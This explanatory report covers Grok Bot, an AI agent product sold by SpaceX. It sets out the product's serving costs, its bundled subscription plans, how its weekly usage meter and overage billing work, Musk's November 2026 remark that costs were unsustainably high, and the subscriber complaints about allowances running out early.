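# Grok Bot's serving costs and the tightening of its weekly usage limits, November 2026

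## Grok Bot, the company behind it and the events of November 2026

Grok Bot is an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps using software and websites. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, has sold it since August 2026 through monthly subscriptions with a weekly usage limit. Over the Halloween weekend, many subscribers reached the limit days before it reset. One of them, with four days still to wait, asked Musk for a reset on his social network X. Musk replied on Sunday, November 1, that the cost of serving Grok Bot had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue", according to Osmonbekov (2026), *Grok Bot is growing fast*, in Fortune. He replied within 23 minutes, according to 송 (2026), *머스크 “그록 봇 서빙 비용, 매출 대비 지속 불가능”*, on the Korean news site Wikitree. By Monday, the technology press was describing the episode as a cut in service, in articles such as TechSpot's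 *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026) and TechRadar's *Elon Musk throttled Grok Bot after its usage costs became ‘unsustainably high’*.

### What Grok Bot does

A Grok Bot subscription includes a computer in a data center, where the subscriber's bots work around the clock. SpaceXAI, as SpaceX's AI unit was then called, made this the first selling point in its launch post of August 11, *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026). Cursor, the coding-tool company that launched the product jointly with SpaceX, gave the specifications in a notice also titled *Introducing Grok Bot*. The computer has a browser, a file system and a terminal (a window for typing commands), and it keeps its files and logins from one day to the next. A subscriber can assign a task, shut their laptop and check on it later from a phone while the work continues.

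The bots sign in to apps the subscriber already uses. When an app offers a connector, a direct channel through which another program can read and change its data, Grok Bot uses it. Otherwise, the model operates the app through the screen, clicking and typing as a person would. This matters in ordinary offices, where much of the software has no usable connector.

One example in the launch post is an operations bot that processes invoices arriving in Gmail. The bot has to find the message, open the attachment, and read the supplier, the amount and the due date. It then opens the accounting software, checks whether the supplier is already on file, enters the figures, and looks at the page again to confirm that the entry went through. If the invoice lacks an order number, someone has to write to the supplier, and the job stays open until the supplier replies. SpaceX designed the bots to return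 to the user only when something needs approval. A chatbot given the same invoice would summarize it and leave the rest to the user.

A subscriber can also run several bots at once. According to Cursor's notice, the bots share one computer but each has its own screen, and they can message each other and pass work along. SpaceX staff often set up one bot as a "chief of staff" over others that handle the inbox, expenses, recruiting or bug fixes. Users can also teach a bot a routine by doing a job once while it follows along. The bot saves the steps and repeats them later, on request or on a schedule. One SpaceX salesman said of a routine he had taught, "I just fully trust it to run forever."

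These testimonials come from SpaceX's own employees, so they are weak evidence of how well Grok Bot works. They are better evidence of how SpaceX expected people to use it, which matters more for cost. The company advertised Grok Bot as a way for each customer to run several agents on long jobs while away from the keyboard.

### xAI, SpaceXAI, SpaceXSI and Cursor

News reports and billing pages use three different names for the company behind Grok Bot. SpaceX acquired Musk's AI company, xAI, on February 2, 2026, according to the index of announcements by SpaceXSI (2026). The unit took the name SpaceXAI in early July, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. On October 4 Musk said that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, with "SI" standing for "Super Intelligence", after President Donald Trump had called for a shift toward that term, according to Chu (2026) in *Elon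 Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*.

The name on a document therefore does not reliably show its date. The company's announcements index now uses the newest name even for older events, including a May agreement with the AI developer Anthropic, made when the unit was still xAI. In early November, Cursor's help pages still listed xAI as the biller of some Grok plans. Whichever name a document uses, SpaceX owns the business, sets the prices and pays for the computing.

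Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI agents that was popular with programmers well before SpaceX bought it. In July 2026, when the two companies introduced a model called Grok 4.5 together, Peers still described Cursor in The Information as a "soon-to-be subsidiary" of SpaceX. When Grok Bot launched a month later, customers of either company could get it, but the two sets of accounts did not merge neatly. On the older plans, Cursor's system counts all Grok Bot use, even for a customer who pays for Grok and doesn't write code. So the most detailed rules about Grok Bot's limits are on Cursor's website, and many of the complaints are on Cursor's forum.

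### How access widened

At launch, Grok Bot was a beta product available only to subscribers on three expensive plans: Cursor Teams Premium, Cursor Ultra and SuperGrok Heavy, the top subscription to the Grok chatbot. Token Plan, a site that tracks AI subscription prices, lists Teams Premium at $120 a seat and Ultra at $200 a month. SuperGrok Heavy had cost $300 a month since it came out in 2025, when Tom's Guide's *Grok 4 just revealed a $300 a month plan* called it the most expensive chatbot subscription on the market. Amplifying's *grok build*, a price snapshot from July 2026, still lists $300 as the highest price for a plan that customers could buy without going through a salesperson.

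Ten days after the launch SpaceX opened the next tier down. SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot is now included with more plans* (2026), dated August 21, added SuperGrok Plus, Cursor Pro+ and the standard version of Cursor Teams. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the company's documentation, has the same list of plans on the same day. There seems to have been a further step within the week. In the announcements index the same headline appears under August 26, this time with plain SuperGrok and Cursor Pro, the entry-level paid plans for individuals at Cursor and close to it at Grok. (The likeliest explanation is that the company updated its post and gave it a new date.)

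| Date in 2026 | Plans that gained Grok Bot | Monthly price |
|---|---|---|
| August 11 | Cursor Teams Premium | $120 a seat |
| | Cursor Ultra | $200 |
| | SuperGrok Heavy | $300 |
| August 21 | Cursor Teams Standard | $40 a seat |
| | Cursor Pro+ | $60 |
| August 26 | Cursor Pro | $20 |
| | SuperGrok | $30 |
| October 12 | The X Subscription: Premium | $30 |
| | The X Subscription: Super | $100 |
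| | The X Subscription: Ultra | $200 |

The lowest price of entry thus fell from $120 to $20 in fifteen days, though the cheaper plans carry smaller allowances. The product had been available only to a small group of customers who had agreed to pay a lot. It now reached a much larger group who had signed up for a coding tool or a chatbot, and whose subscriptions now included an always-on agent at no extra charge.

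When SpaceX opened Grok Bot to large organizations on September 3, it gave those with a Grok or Cursor enterprise contract two weeks of use at no extra charge. They could invite all their employees, including those without a paid seat. Such offers are a normal way to win business customers, but SpaceX had no matching revenue to cover the computing costs of those two weeks. It has not published how many people took up the offer.

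The biggest change came on October 12 with The X Subscription, a single plan covering Grok, Grok Bot, Cursor and the paid features of X. Smith (2026), in *One Bill for Grok, Cursor, and X*, described it as SpaceX's attempt to charge developers for Grok, Cursor and X on a single bill. SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) lists a free basic tier, Plus at $8 a month, Premium at $30, Super at $100 and Ultra at $200. Only Premium, Super and Ultra include Grok Bot, according to Cursor's *Plans and billing*. Teams pay the same per seat as individuals.

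By SpaceX's reckoning, Premium combined three subscriptions that had cost $90 a month in total, for what SuperGrok alone used to cost. But all use now draws on one weekly pool, so a long afternoon of coding in Cursor leaves less for Grok Bot.

SpaceX also published the relative size of each pool. Premium includes four times as much use as Plus, Super fifteen times and Ultra fifty times. Ultra subscribers therefore get 12.5 times as much use as Premium subscribers for less than seven times the price, or nearly twice as much per dollar. (SpaceXSI rounds the ratio down to 12 on its Grok Bot product page.) This is an ordinary volume discount, and it costs the seller little if most Ultra subscribers leave much of their pool unused. That assumption is riskier for agents than for a chatbot, because agents can run on a schedule overnight and use the pool while the subscriber sleeps.

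In its October announcement, SpaceX promised customers that each new tier would provide more use per dollar than the comparable plan it replaced, and promised existing subscribers that nothing would change if they kept their current plans. These promises help explain the anger that followed. Musk's reply about unsustainable costs came twenty days after the announcement.

### Tokens, compute and the weekly allowance

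A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. AI companies charge developers who build on their models a list price per million tokens, with a higher rate for what the model writes than for what it reads. In the invoice example, the email, the attachment, the contents of each screen and the model's own notes on what to do next all add to the token count.

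Processing tokens takes compute, or computing capacity, which in practice mostly means AI chips in data centers. Compute is scarce, so using it has a cost even for a company that owns its chips. SpaceX rents data center capacity to other AI companies, and it cannot rent out a chip while that chip is processing a subscriber's invoices.

Serving cost is what a company spends on compute to run a finished model for its users. It rises with every task, whereas training, the work of making the model, costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a million. Musk was talking about serving cost on November 1.

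The weekly allowance is the amount of use a subscription includes each week, and subscribers see how much of it they have used as a percentage. Someone whose week resets on Thursday and who reaches 100% on Sunday has to wait four days or pay extra. For Grok Bot, the percentage depends much more on how much work the agents do than on how many messages the subscriber sends.

A Premium subscriber at $30 a month brings in about $7 a week, an Ultra subscriber about $46, and someone on the older Cursor Pro plan less than $5. That money also has to cover the chatbot, the coding tool and, on the new plans, the paid features of X. If a week of agent work costs more to serve than the customer pays, SpaceX loses money, and the loss grows as the customer finds more uses for the product, up to the limit set by the allowance.

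### Timeline

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 11 | SpaceX launches Grok Bot in beta on desktop and iPhone, for subscribers to three high-priced plans. |
| August 21–26 | SpaceX extends access in two steps, down to the $20 Cursor Pro plan. |
| August 29 | Grok Bot gains a closer integration with X. |
| September 3 | SpaceX opens Grok Bot to large organizations, with two free weeks for existing enterprise customers. |
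| September 28 | SpaceX introduces Team Bots, which a whole group of colleagues can share. |
| October 4 | Musk announces that SpaceXAI will become SpaceXSI. |
| October 12 | The X Subscription goes on sale to new customers. |
| October 20 | SpaceX tells analysts that Grok Bot has reached 800,000 paid weekly users. |
| October 31–November 1 | Subscribers report that their allowances have run out early, and Musk replies to one of them about the cost. |
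| November 2–3 | TechSpot, TechRadar and Fortune cover the reply and the reaction to it. |
| By early December | Grok Bot is out of beta, according to SpaceX's product page. |

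## What Musk and SpaceX said about the cost

Almost everything SpaceX has told subscribers about the episode is in one sentence, which Musk posted in reply to a customer.

### The exchange on November 1

The customer posts on X as @DogecoinNorway. 송 reports that at 20:11 UTC the customer asked whether there was any chance of a Grok Bot reset and added that many people's usage had run out very fast that week. A reset would have returned the meter to zero before the week ended. TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok Bot was throttled because costs were ‘unsustainably high’* quotes the subscriber as writing, "Normally I don't even reach 100%." Musk's full reply, at 20:34, was: "The cost of serving Grok Bot was unsustainably high relative to revenue."

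X encodes the posting time in each post's ID, and the IDs of these two posts confirm both times. (Some Asian outlets date the reply to November 2 because it was already Monday there.) By then, the reply had about 5.77 million views.

Сизов (2026) pointed out in *Ілон Маск обмежує ліміти Grok Bot через «неприйнятно високі» витрати* that Musk did not raise the subject on his main feed. He was still promoting the product there, and about ten minutes before he answered the subscriber, he posted that Grok Bot could help people buy presents for their families.

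About an hour after the first reply, Musk answered someone else complaining about the limits. He asked whether upgrading to the plan with more usage would be too expensive, according to TechSpot.

A third remark is poorly attested. Basenor, a blog that follows Musk's companies, reported that he had joked on the same subject that people deserve to have RAM (a computer's working memory) too. The blog took this to mean that SpaceX was spreading its computing capacity more widely. 송 found the joke only in Basenor and the sentence about cost in four other outlets, and relied on the latter. Musk may have written both, since he posts a great deal. But even if the joke is genuine, it is too vague to explain changes to anyone's allowance.

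### What the reply admits

Musk did not mention limits or say what the cost was a reason for. He may have meant that SpaceX had made allowances run out faster because the bot cost too much, or only that the company could not afford to give out free resets. The past tense favors the first meaning, though one verb in a post on X is weak evidence. Someone refusing a reset because of cost would more naturally write that the cost *is* too high, whereas "was" suggests that SpaceX had already done something about it.

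The phrase "relative to revenue" is also vague. Musk did not say that SpaceX spends more on serving Grok Bot than it earns from the product. A serving cost of 80% of revenue could also be unsustainable, because the remaining 20% has to cover staff, training and everything else.

Grok Bot also has no price of its own, so its revenue depends on how much of each bundled subscription the company credits to it. SpaceX counted 800,000 paid weekly users in October. Before any such split, their subscriptions would bring in $16 million a month if all were on the $20 plan and $160 million if all were on a $200 plan. Musk gave no figure for revenue or cost.

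The reply is still better evidence than most company statements, because it was against Musk's interest. SpaceX's shares trade publicly, and twelve days earlier he had told analysts that Grok Bot was growing faster than any product he had ever seen. Saying that it cost too much to run did not help his case to investors. He had no obvious reason to invent a cost problem, so it is reasonable to believe that SpaceX had one.

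But the remark was also useful to Musk in the conversation. Customers will probably accept a loss more readily from a company that says it could not afford to go on than from one that simply wants more money. Hearing this also prepares them to pay more, and Musk asked about upgrading an hour later.

Upgrades offset SpaceX's high costs only for some customers. Super costs 3.3 times as much as Premium and provides 3.75 times the allowance, and the volume discount on Ultra is larger still. If a given amount of use costs SpaceX the same on every plan, a subscriber who upgrades and then uses up the new allowance raises the company's ratio of cost to revenue. SpaceX gains from people who need only a little more, because someone who moves from Premium to Super and only doubles their use pays more than three times as much.

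Some commentators read the reply as a confession about the whole industry. Ghedin (2026), in *Elon Musk admite que o Grok Bot custa caro demais para operar*, published a column by the writer David Gerard under a summary saying that Musk had confessed what no AI company wants to admit. Gerard contrasted the high costs with a recent post in which Musk had predicted an age of abundance. 74 minutes after Musk's reply, Amjad Masad, the head of the coding company Replit, warned people who were enjoying subsidized AI subscriptions to prepare for a "rug pull", a sudden withdrawal of what they had been getting. 송, who reports the warning, notes that Masad named no company. Musk was talking about one product, less than three months old, on plans whose prices SpaceX had chosen, so his reply doesn't show whether other companies have the same problem.

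### Whether SpaceX cut the limits on purpose

Most of the press claimed more than Musk had said. The technology news site TechCrunch published an influential early account on November 2. In Сизов's Ukrainian version, Musk "confirmed" that the emptied allowances were not a glitch, but the only evidence is his sentence about cost. Schock (2026), in *Musk bremst Grok Bot*, summarized the TechCrunch story in German under a subheading that translates as "Musk: That was not an error".

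In China, 黄 (2026) attributed the inference to Musk himself. *Grok Bot暗暗砍额度，马斯克承认：成本难持续*, which also drew on TechCrunch, reported that Musk had replied that the cost was unsustainable and that the unusual drain on allowances was not a system fault. The second claim is not in his reply. Begeek's *Grok Bot* (2026), in French, likewise presents the reply as confirmation that there was no bug. TechRadar reported that Musk had "intentionally limited" what subscribers could use.

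The Ukrainian, German and Chinese articles all go back to TechCrunch, so their agreement is not independent evidence for its reading of one sentence. International Business Times UK's *Grok Bot Users Say Limits Hit 100% Overnight* (2026) was more careful, noting that Musk had not clarified whether the cause was the limits themselves, the way SpaceX counted usage, or an error in the display.

The timing also weakens the "no glitch" reading. TechCrunch's most striking examples were people whose usage had jumped from 50% to 100% overnight without their using Grok Bot. Сизов links to two posts as evidence of this, but their ID numbers show that they were posted about two and a half hours and six hours after Musk's reply. Others may have described the same thing earlier. But Musk was answering someone who had run out too fast over the course of a week, which is a different complaint, so his reply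 is weak evidence about what caused the overnight jumps.

Even so, a deliberate cut is the most likely explanation. For one thing, it would explain why Musk answered the question by talking about the cost of serving the bot. That would have been a strange answer if people had been running out early because of a faulty meter.

A cut could also explain the overnight jumps. If SpaceX halved an allowance midweek, a subscriber who had used 50% of the old allowance would have used 100% of the new one without running another task. If SpaceX had instead raised the amount each task uses up, the meter would have climbed faster from then on, but it would not have moved for someone whose bots were idle unless SpaceX also recalculated earlier tasks. A counting fault could produce either pattern, so the jumps alone don't establish the cause.

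The company's response to an earlier fault supports the same conclusion. According to Chen's *xAI Resets Grok Build Beta Usage Limits After Caching Fix*, xAI restored subscribers' quotas after fixing a caching problem in its coding tool, Grok Build, which was then in beta. Caching reuses a model's processing of text it has already read. When Musk was asked directly for a reset in November, he offered neither that nor a technical explanation.

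SpaceX did not say whether it had changed the limits and did not confirm an adjustment to any tier, according to the Indian news site Moneycontrol.

### Before and after the reply

Musk had been talking about Grok Bot's costs for two months by then. Late on August 31, five days after SpaceX extended access to the $20 Cursor plan, he announced upgrades that included "automatic token optimization", according to Basenor's *Grok Bot Is Getting Cheaper* (2026). The general idea is to do the same work with fewer tokens. He said it was coming "soon" but gave no date.

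Basenor described the feature as a way to lower what users pay each time the model runs. Grok Bot's subscribers pay by the month, so they would notice it only if their allowance lasted longer. At the end of October, many of them found that it ran out sooner. The feature may have been late, or it may have saved too little to keep up with growing use. Either way, the announcement makes it hard to believe that the cost surprised SpaceX in November.

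Subscribers also had some reason to distrust promises about limits. In May, after complaints about limits on making images and videos with Grok, Musk publicly promised to raise them. By late June, paying SuperGrok subscribers were reporting lower limits instead, according to Basenor, as summarized by 송. Even on the $300 Heavy plan, the number of videos a subscriber could make before the next reset had settled at about 80, down from more than 100 at the start of the year. These figures come from Basenor alone, and xAI has not confirmed them.

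SpaceX gave subscribers little more information after November 1. It did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, Osmonbekov reported on November 3. 黄 wrote the same day that Musk had not said how SpaceX would adjust the limits, and Сизов wrote much the same a day later. SpaceX does not appear to have announced a general reset or restored the earlier allowances in the weeks that followed.

SpaceX has not published what an average Grok Bot user costs to serve or how much revenue it credits to the product. It also has not said how large any cut was, so a subscriber cannot work out how much less a $30 plan now buys. TechSpot could not establish whether the change affected only the cheapest plan or all of them. Knowing this would help in judging the motive, because a cut to the cheapest plan alone would look like an attempt to move subscribers to more expensive ones, while a cut to every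 plan would fit a general shortage of money or chips.

On November 10, xAI did report that usage data on grok.com was slow or unavailable for some users, according to *xAI* (2026) from outages.live, a site that tracks service failures. The fault also affected the interfaces that other software uses to read the data. SpaceX's usage reporting can therefore break, but this incident came nine days after Musk's reply and involved figures that failed to load, not allowances that jumped to 100%.

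## How the weekly limit is measured and charged

Cursor explains in detail on its help pages how Grok Bot subscribers use up a weekly allowance and what they pay for use beyond it, but it does not publish the size of any allowance. The main page, *Plans and billing*, changed around the time of the complaints. The October 25 version covered only legacy plans, meaning the older Cursor and SuperGrok subscriptions. By November 3, Cursor had added The X Subscription, which counts and charges for use differently.

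### What the percentage measures

On August 19, eight days after the launch, Cursor added an explanation of Grok Bot's free trial, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Help* (2026). The trial is a credit that a new user has seven days to spend. Cursor deducts from it according to tokens and agent steps (single actions within a task, such as opening a web page), not messages sent. One large task can use up the whole credit, and Cursor does not restore it.

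Paid use works in much the same way. In the Cursor forum thread *Grok Bot Ultra users*, someone replying to a subscriber said the meter counts the bot's tool use, its browsing, any helper agents it starts and its rereading of the conversation at every turn.

Cursor gives no formula for converting steps and tokens into the percentage that subscribers see, and it describes the legacy allowances only relative to one another. Ultra has the "highest weekly usage", Pro+ has "generous weekly usage, below Ultra", and Pro has less than Pro+. Cursor left this wording unchanged between October 25 and November 3, and it would still have been accurate if SpaceX had halved every allowance in between. The help pages are therefore good evidence of the rules, but not of the allowances' size before and after the complaints.

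Cursor has been more open about how much coding use its plans include. In May, before SpaceX owned it, Cursor stated its plans' monthly coding allowance in dollars: $70 on the $60 Pro+ plan and $400 on the $200 Ultra plan. Customers would have noticed a cut to those figures immediately.

### A week on each system

| | Legacy plans | The X Subscription |
|---|---|---|
| What the weekly allowance covers | Grok Bot only | Grok Bot, Cursor and the Grok apps |
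| How subscribers pay for extra use | On-demand usage, on a monthly bill afterwards | Prepaid credit |
| Default setting for individuals | On-demand usage off | Automatic top-ups off |
| Price of extra use | API price, with no markup | Same rate per model as included use |
| Optional cap | On-demand monthly limit | Monthly additional usage limit |

Suppose a programmer on the legacy Cursor Pro plan has a Grok Bot week that starts on Thursday, and her bots use 100% of the allowance by Sunday evening. If she has never turned on on-demand usage, Grok Bot stops until Thursday and she pays nothing extra. She can still code in Cursor, because that draws on a different budget.

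Suppose instead that she has enabled on-demand usage with a monthly limit of $50. Her bots keep working, and from Sunday evening Cursor charges her the API price, the list price for developers. By Tuesday she has spent $48, and a bot starts a long job that will cost $9. The limit does not interrupt a bot that is already working, so the job finishes and her spending reaches $57. On-demand usage then stops until she raises the limit or a new billing month begins. On Thursday she gets a new weekly allowance, and her bots can work again within it.

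Cursor's system does not enforce spending limits instantly, according to the company's November 18 help page, *Usage-based charges*. Stopping a job halfway could leave an invoice half entered in someone's accounts, so there is also a practical reason to let it finish.

On legacy plans, Cursor bills customers up to their limit and credits the small amount above it, so the programmer does not pay the extra $7 at first. But if she raises her limit to $60 in the same billing month to keep her bots running, Cursor may then bill her for the $7.

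Employees on legacy Teams plans are more exposed to extra charges because on-demand usage is on by default. Their bots can run these up overnight unless an administrator has turned on-demand usage off or set a limit.

Suppose instead that the programmer is on the Premium tier of The X Subscription. By Saturday she has used 50% of her pool on coding in Cursor and 10% on chatting and making images with Grok, which leaves 40% for Grok Bot. When the pool runs out on Sunday, she also loses her included use of Grok models in Cursor until the pool refreshes.

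Users pay nothing extra unless they have bought credit or turned on Auto Top-up. If they buy $20 of credit, SpaceX charges them immediately and they have a year to use it. With Auto Top-up, SpaceX charges their saved card whenever their balance falls below a level they choose. A bot working through the night could trigger several payments, though users can set a monthly limit on extra use.

The same credit pays for other companies' models in Cursor, such as Claude and GPT, which the pool doesn't cover. If a user has bought $20 of credit to code with Claude and her pool runs out overnight, Grok Bot could spend the money before she wakes up.

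Prepayment makes an unexpected bill less likely, but xAI warned SuperGrok subscribers in its *FAQ*, last updated on July 6, that an action paid for with extra credits costs more than the same action within the plan. Cursor's figures from May show how this can happen even when the rate per token is the same. A dollar spent on the Ultra plan bought two dollars' worth of coding at list prices, while a dollar spent on extra use bought one dollar's worth.

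### Rules that can surprise subscribers

A SuperGrok customer can link their Grok account to a Cursor account, which then receives a Grok Bot allowance. If that Cursor account already has a paid plan, Grok Bot uses the larger of the two allowances rather than their sum, and the two subscriptions are still billed separately. Cursor Ultra and SuperGrok Heavy count as the same tier, so someone who buys both pays $500 a month in total and gets no more Grok Bot use than with either one alone.

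The October 31 version of Cursor's *Link SuperGrok for Grok Bot* says the settings menu offers the link only when linking would raise the subscriber's usage. This keeps an Ultra customer from making a pointless link, but it doesn't stop someone who has already linked SuperGrok Heavy from buying Ultra.

The link is also permanent, and neither subscribers nor Cursor's support staff can move it to another Cursor account. Tech Dev Notes found this rule in the help pages as early as August 21. Someone who links the wrong account has to keep using it to get the allowance.

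When a subscriber moves to a smaller plan, the work their bots have already done that week still counts and may exceed the new limit. The change can take up to 24 hours to appear, so it could look like an overnight jump. Downgrades probably don't explain most of the complaints, because it is unlikely that many people downgraded on the same weekend. But the rule shows that Cursor's system can measure past use against a smaller allowance, as it would have to if a midweek cut to the limit caused the jumps from 50% to 100%.

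SpaceX can also reset an individual subscriber's limit. By November 3, two days after Musk answered the customer who had asked for a reset, Cursor's help page offered subscribers on The X Subscription a chance to earn one by inviting a friend to Grok Bot. The October 25 version did not mention this offer. A reset can require up to another week of computing for that subscriber, so SpaceX was rewarding referrals with the resource that Musk had just described as too expensive.

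### Whether the shared pool caused the shortage

Moving to The X Subscription could leave a subscriber with less Grok Bot use even if SpaceX never cut an allowance. SpaceX has not published the relevant sizes, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a customer's old plans included 100 units a week for coding, 100 for the Grok apps and 150 for Grok Bot, and the new plan has a single weekly pool of 200. If the customer uses 80 units on coding and 20 in the Grok apps, 100 are left for Grok Bot, a third less than before. Another customer with the same old plans who uses only Grok Bot would now have 200 units for it, a third more.

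In this example SpaceX would still be keeping its launch promise. SpaceXSI told customers that each new plan would include at least twice as much coding with its own models as the comparable Cursor plan. A subscriber could get that much only by using the whole pool for coding.

The new plans also give programmers a reason to use more of the pool. They now pay extra for Claude or GPT from the first request, so some will switch to Grok models, which leaves less of the pool for their bots.

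Pooling also removes a common way of saving Grok Bot usage. In the forum thread, the subscriber who was running out was advised to let Grok Bot coordinate the work and pass the programming to Cursor's agents, which draw on a separate allowance. On The X Subscription, Grok Bot and Cursor's agents draw on the same pool.

There are good arguments for pooling, though. When xAI combined the limits for Grok's chat, image, voice and coding tools in June, it explained that people often used up their limit in one product while they still had usage left in another. Grok Bot's separate allowance created the same problem. A SuperGrok Heavy subscriber wrote in the same forum thread that after two and a half days he had used 70% of his Grok Bot allowance and only 6% of his SuperGrok one. He would probably have been better off with a shared pool.

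Pooling is a plausible cause for some subscribers, given the dates. The customer who wrote to Musk on November 1 had four days left in their weekly limit, so that week had begun around October 29. By then The X Subscription was on sale, and SpaceX was gradually offering existing subscribers the option to switch. Someone who switched in late October would have been comparing a shared pool with their old separate allowance. Their meter could also have risen while Grok Bot was idle if they had left a coding agent running in Cursor.

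But switching was optional, and SpaceX did not offer it to everyone at once. Shortages caused by switching alone would have been spread over the second half of October and would not have affected people who kept their legacy plans. The sudden rise in complaints around one weekend fits a central change to the limits better than it fits switching.

Grok Bot probably drew on the shared pool from the launch of the new plans, but the help pages don't rule out that SpaceX added it only in the last week of October. In that case, everyone on the new plans would have lost a separate allowance just before the complaints began. SpaceXSI said in its October 12 announcement that the pool covered the Grok apps, the Grok tab on X and Cursor, without naming Grok Bot. By October 31, Cursor was telling subscribers that Grok Bot drew on the pool too. Cursor seems to have been slow to update its documentation,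 since the October 25 version of its main page didn't mention The X Subscription at all, almost two weeks after the launch.

### What the contracts allow

SpaceX did not need to warn its American customers before cutting their allowances, at least under its standard terms. In SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which it last updated on October 27, the company reserves the right to limit use at its sole discretion "to accommodate system resources or usage needs". A customer could argue that this clause is about how fast people use the service, not how much of it they have bought. But SpaceXSI also reserves the right to modify the service for any reason, including financial ones. (Customers on The X Subscription also have a separate set of terms for bundled plans.)

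The *Terms of Service* of Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor, are even more explicit. Anysphere may limit features at any time without notice, and it accepts no liability for changes to features that customers have paid for. These terms were online on September 1, and ConductAtlas, which summarizes such contracts, dates them to January 13, 2026.

Both companies promise notice before they raise prices. SpaceXSI also has to wait until the customer's next renewal, so the customer can cancel first. Halving an allowance raises the price of a given amount of work as much as doubling the subscription fee does. SpaceX would have to notify Premium subscribers before charging them $60 instead of $30, but it could halve what they get for $30 in the middle of a week without notice.

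Customers would also have trouble holding SpaceX to what it has said in public. SpaceXSI's October promise to existing subscribers covered their "current plan, price, and features" but not the amount of use. Its terms exclude from the agreement any comments that employees or representatives make to customers, and this presumably applies to Musk's replies on X.

Customers in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland have somewhat more protection, because SpaceXSI needs a "reasonable and valid basis" for modifying the service there. Its examples of a valid basis include a change in its business because of "financial circumstances", which would probably cover a product that costs too much relative to its revenue.

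## What subscribers reported when their usage ran out

The best outside evidence of whether Grok Bot's allowances shrank comes from subscribers' usage meters. Over the Halloween weekend, many subscribers described on X and Reddit what their meters showed. People had been complaining about Grok Bot's limits and billing on Cursor's forum since August.

### The Halloween weekend

黄 reproduced an X post about one of the jumps in usage from 50% to 100%. International Business Times UK wrote on November 3 that some allowances had run out overnight and others had "fluctuated".

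TechSpot had collected more complaints the day before. One user's usage had gone from 56% to 100% in an hour, and another user said that SpaceX had halved the cap. Someone else worked out from their own usage that Grok Bot now cost three times as much. Others said they never normally reached the limit but were now reaching it without using agents or giving Grok Bot any heavy work.

TechSpot did not name these people or say which plans they had. It also did not say whether the user whose meter rose 44 points in an hour had a bot working at the time, which greatly affects how to interpret that user's account.

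So many people described sudden jumps that some almost certainly happened, but the complaints don't show how common the jumps were. A counting fault that hit one in a thousand of Grok Bot's 800,000 paid weekly users would have affected 800 people, enough to fill a few Reddit threads and supply every quotation in the press. If SpaceX had halved everyone's allowance, the posts might have looked much the same, because a subscriber whose meter goes from 10% to 20% may not notice.

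### "Indirect rug pull"

The term "rug pull" in TechSpot's headline comes from cryptocurrency, where it means that a coin's promoters take investors' money and abandon the project. Subscribers presumably called this one "indirect" because SpaceX kept the price the same but, as they saw it, gave them less for it.

Some Reddit users, who found out about the tighter limits from the usage meter, were angrier about the lack of notice than the contracts seem to justify. But with a few days' notice, they could have paused less important routines and saved their allowance for work with a deadline.

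Other users defended SpaceX. In one of the X posts that 黄 translated, a user argued that Grok Bot creates far more value than it costs, especially for companies willing to pay a lot. Another user noted that many people were complaining, but preferred a reasonable price to a product that SpaceX had to subsidize. That user thought customers would stay if the product was good enough.

A third suggested selling Grok Bot to small businesses like a worker, with its own computer, email address and phone number, for $12 an hour. At that rate, the $200 Ultra plan would buy less than 17 hours of work a month, and a bot that worked day and night for 30 days would cost $8,640. None of these people denied that subscribers were getting less for their money. They thought the old price had been too low, which is close to what Musk had said. (People who reply to Musk on X are no more a random sample than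 people who complain on Reddit.)

### Earlier complaints about the limits

In late August, a Cursor customer who had tried Grok Bot after a promotional email found that they had used up its weekly allowance and were being charged for further usage. The customer had enabled on-demand usage but saw no warning when the meter reached 100%. The charges appeared later on the Cursor dashboard, which did not show which product had caused them. In the forum thread *Grok Bot gives no warning before weekly usage spills into paid On-Demand*, the customer asked Cursor to require confirmation before paid usage begins. A Cursor employee replied that the system was working as intended and promised to pass on the request, but gave no date for a change.

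The employee also advised setting the on-demand limit to $0, but later corrected this. A $0 limit stops paid charges, but it doesn't protect credits earned through referrals or promotions, which Grok Bot spends first. The employee said the only reliable protection was to watch the meter and pause the bot when it neared 100%. This advice doesn't suit people who bought Grok Bot to work while they slept.

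Another customer in the thread wanted on-demand usage only for Cursor's cloud agents. Cursor could not restrict it to one product, so he ran the agents on his own server and reported saving hundreds of dollars a month. Weak spending controls therefore cost SpaceX some revenue and annoyed its customers.

By September 10, an independent developer on the $200 plan had started the thread *Grok Bot Ultra users* after using nearly all of his weekly allowance in three days. Cursor's support staff checked his account and confirmed that he had used 65% after the first day, 84% after the second and 99% after the third. He had noticed the problem on the first day and cut back. He was already spending about $600 a month on AI subscriptions and could not comfortably pay for extra use. He liked Grok Bot and wanted to use it more, but had become hesitant to give it work.

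His figures also roughly indicate the size of an Ultra allowance at the time. On the second and third days, his bots processed around 284 million tokens while the meter rose 34 points, or about 8.4 million tokens per point. At that rate, the full weekly allowance would cover some 835 million tokens of similar work. About 84% of the tokens he used were cache reads, which are text the model had already processed. Cursor does not count every token equally, so another subscriber's total could be quite different. But a second export from the same developer in November would have shown roughly how much his allowance had changed. The complaints quoted by TechSpot and 黄 included no token counts.

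The thread also shows that an Ultra subscriber could run out in three days in September, when nobody was alleging a cut, so running out four days early in November is weak evidence of a cut by itself. The customer who wrote to Musk had a stronger complaint because, according to TechRadar, they did not normally reach 100%.

In the September thread, the SuperGrok Heavy subscriber who was also running out early wrote that he was "LOVING" Grok Bot but worried that it would prove "economically infeasible" and force him to look for alternatives. He asked for a choice of cheaper models. Another reader had been about to buy Ultra but decided against it, concluding that even that plan would not be enough. Tight limits can therefore put people off the upgrades that Musk later recommended.

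### Charges to the wrong budget

More seriously, several customers reported that Grok Bot was spending their Cursor credits while it still had weekly allowance left. Cursor had told Pro subscribers by email that Grok Bot came with a usage pool separate from their Cursor usage. The day the email arrived, one subscriber wrote in the late August thread that the bot was using up his referral credits with the weekly meter at only 30%.

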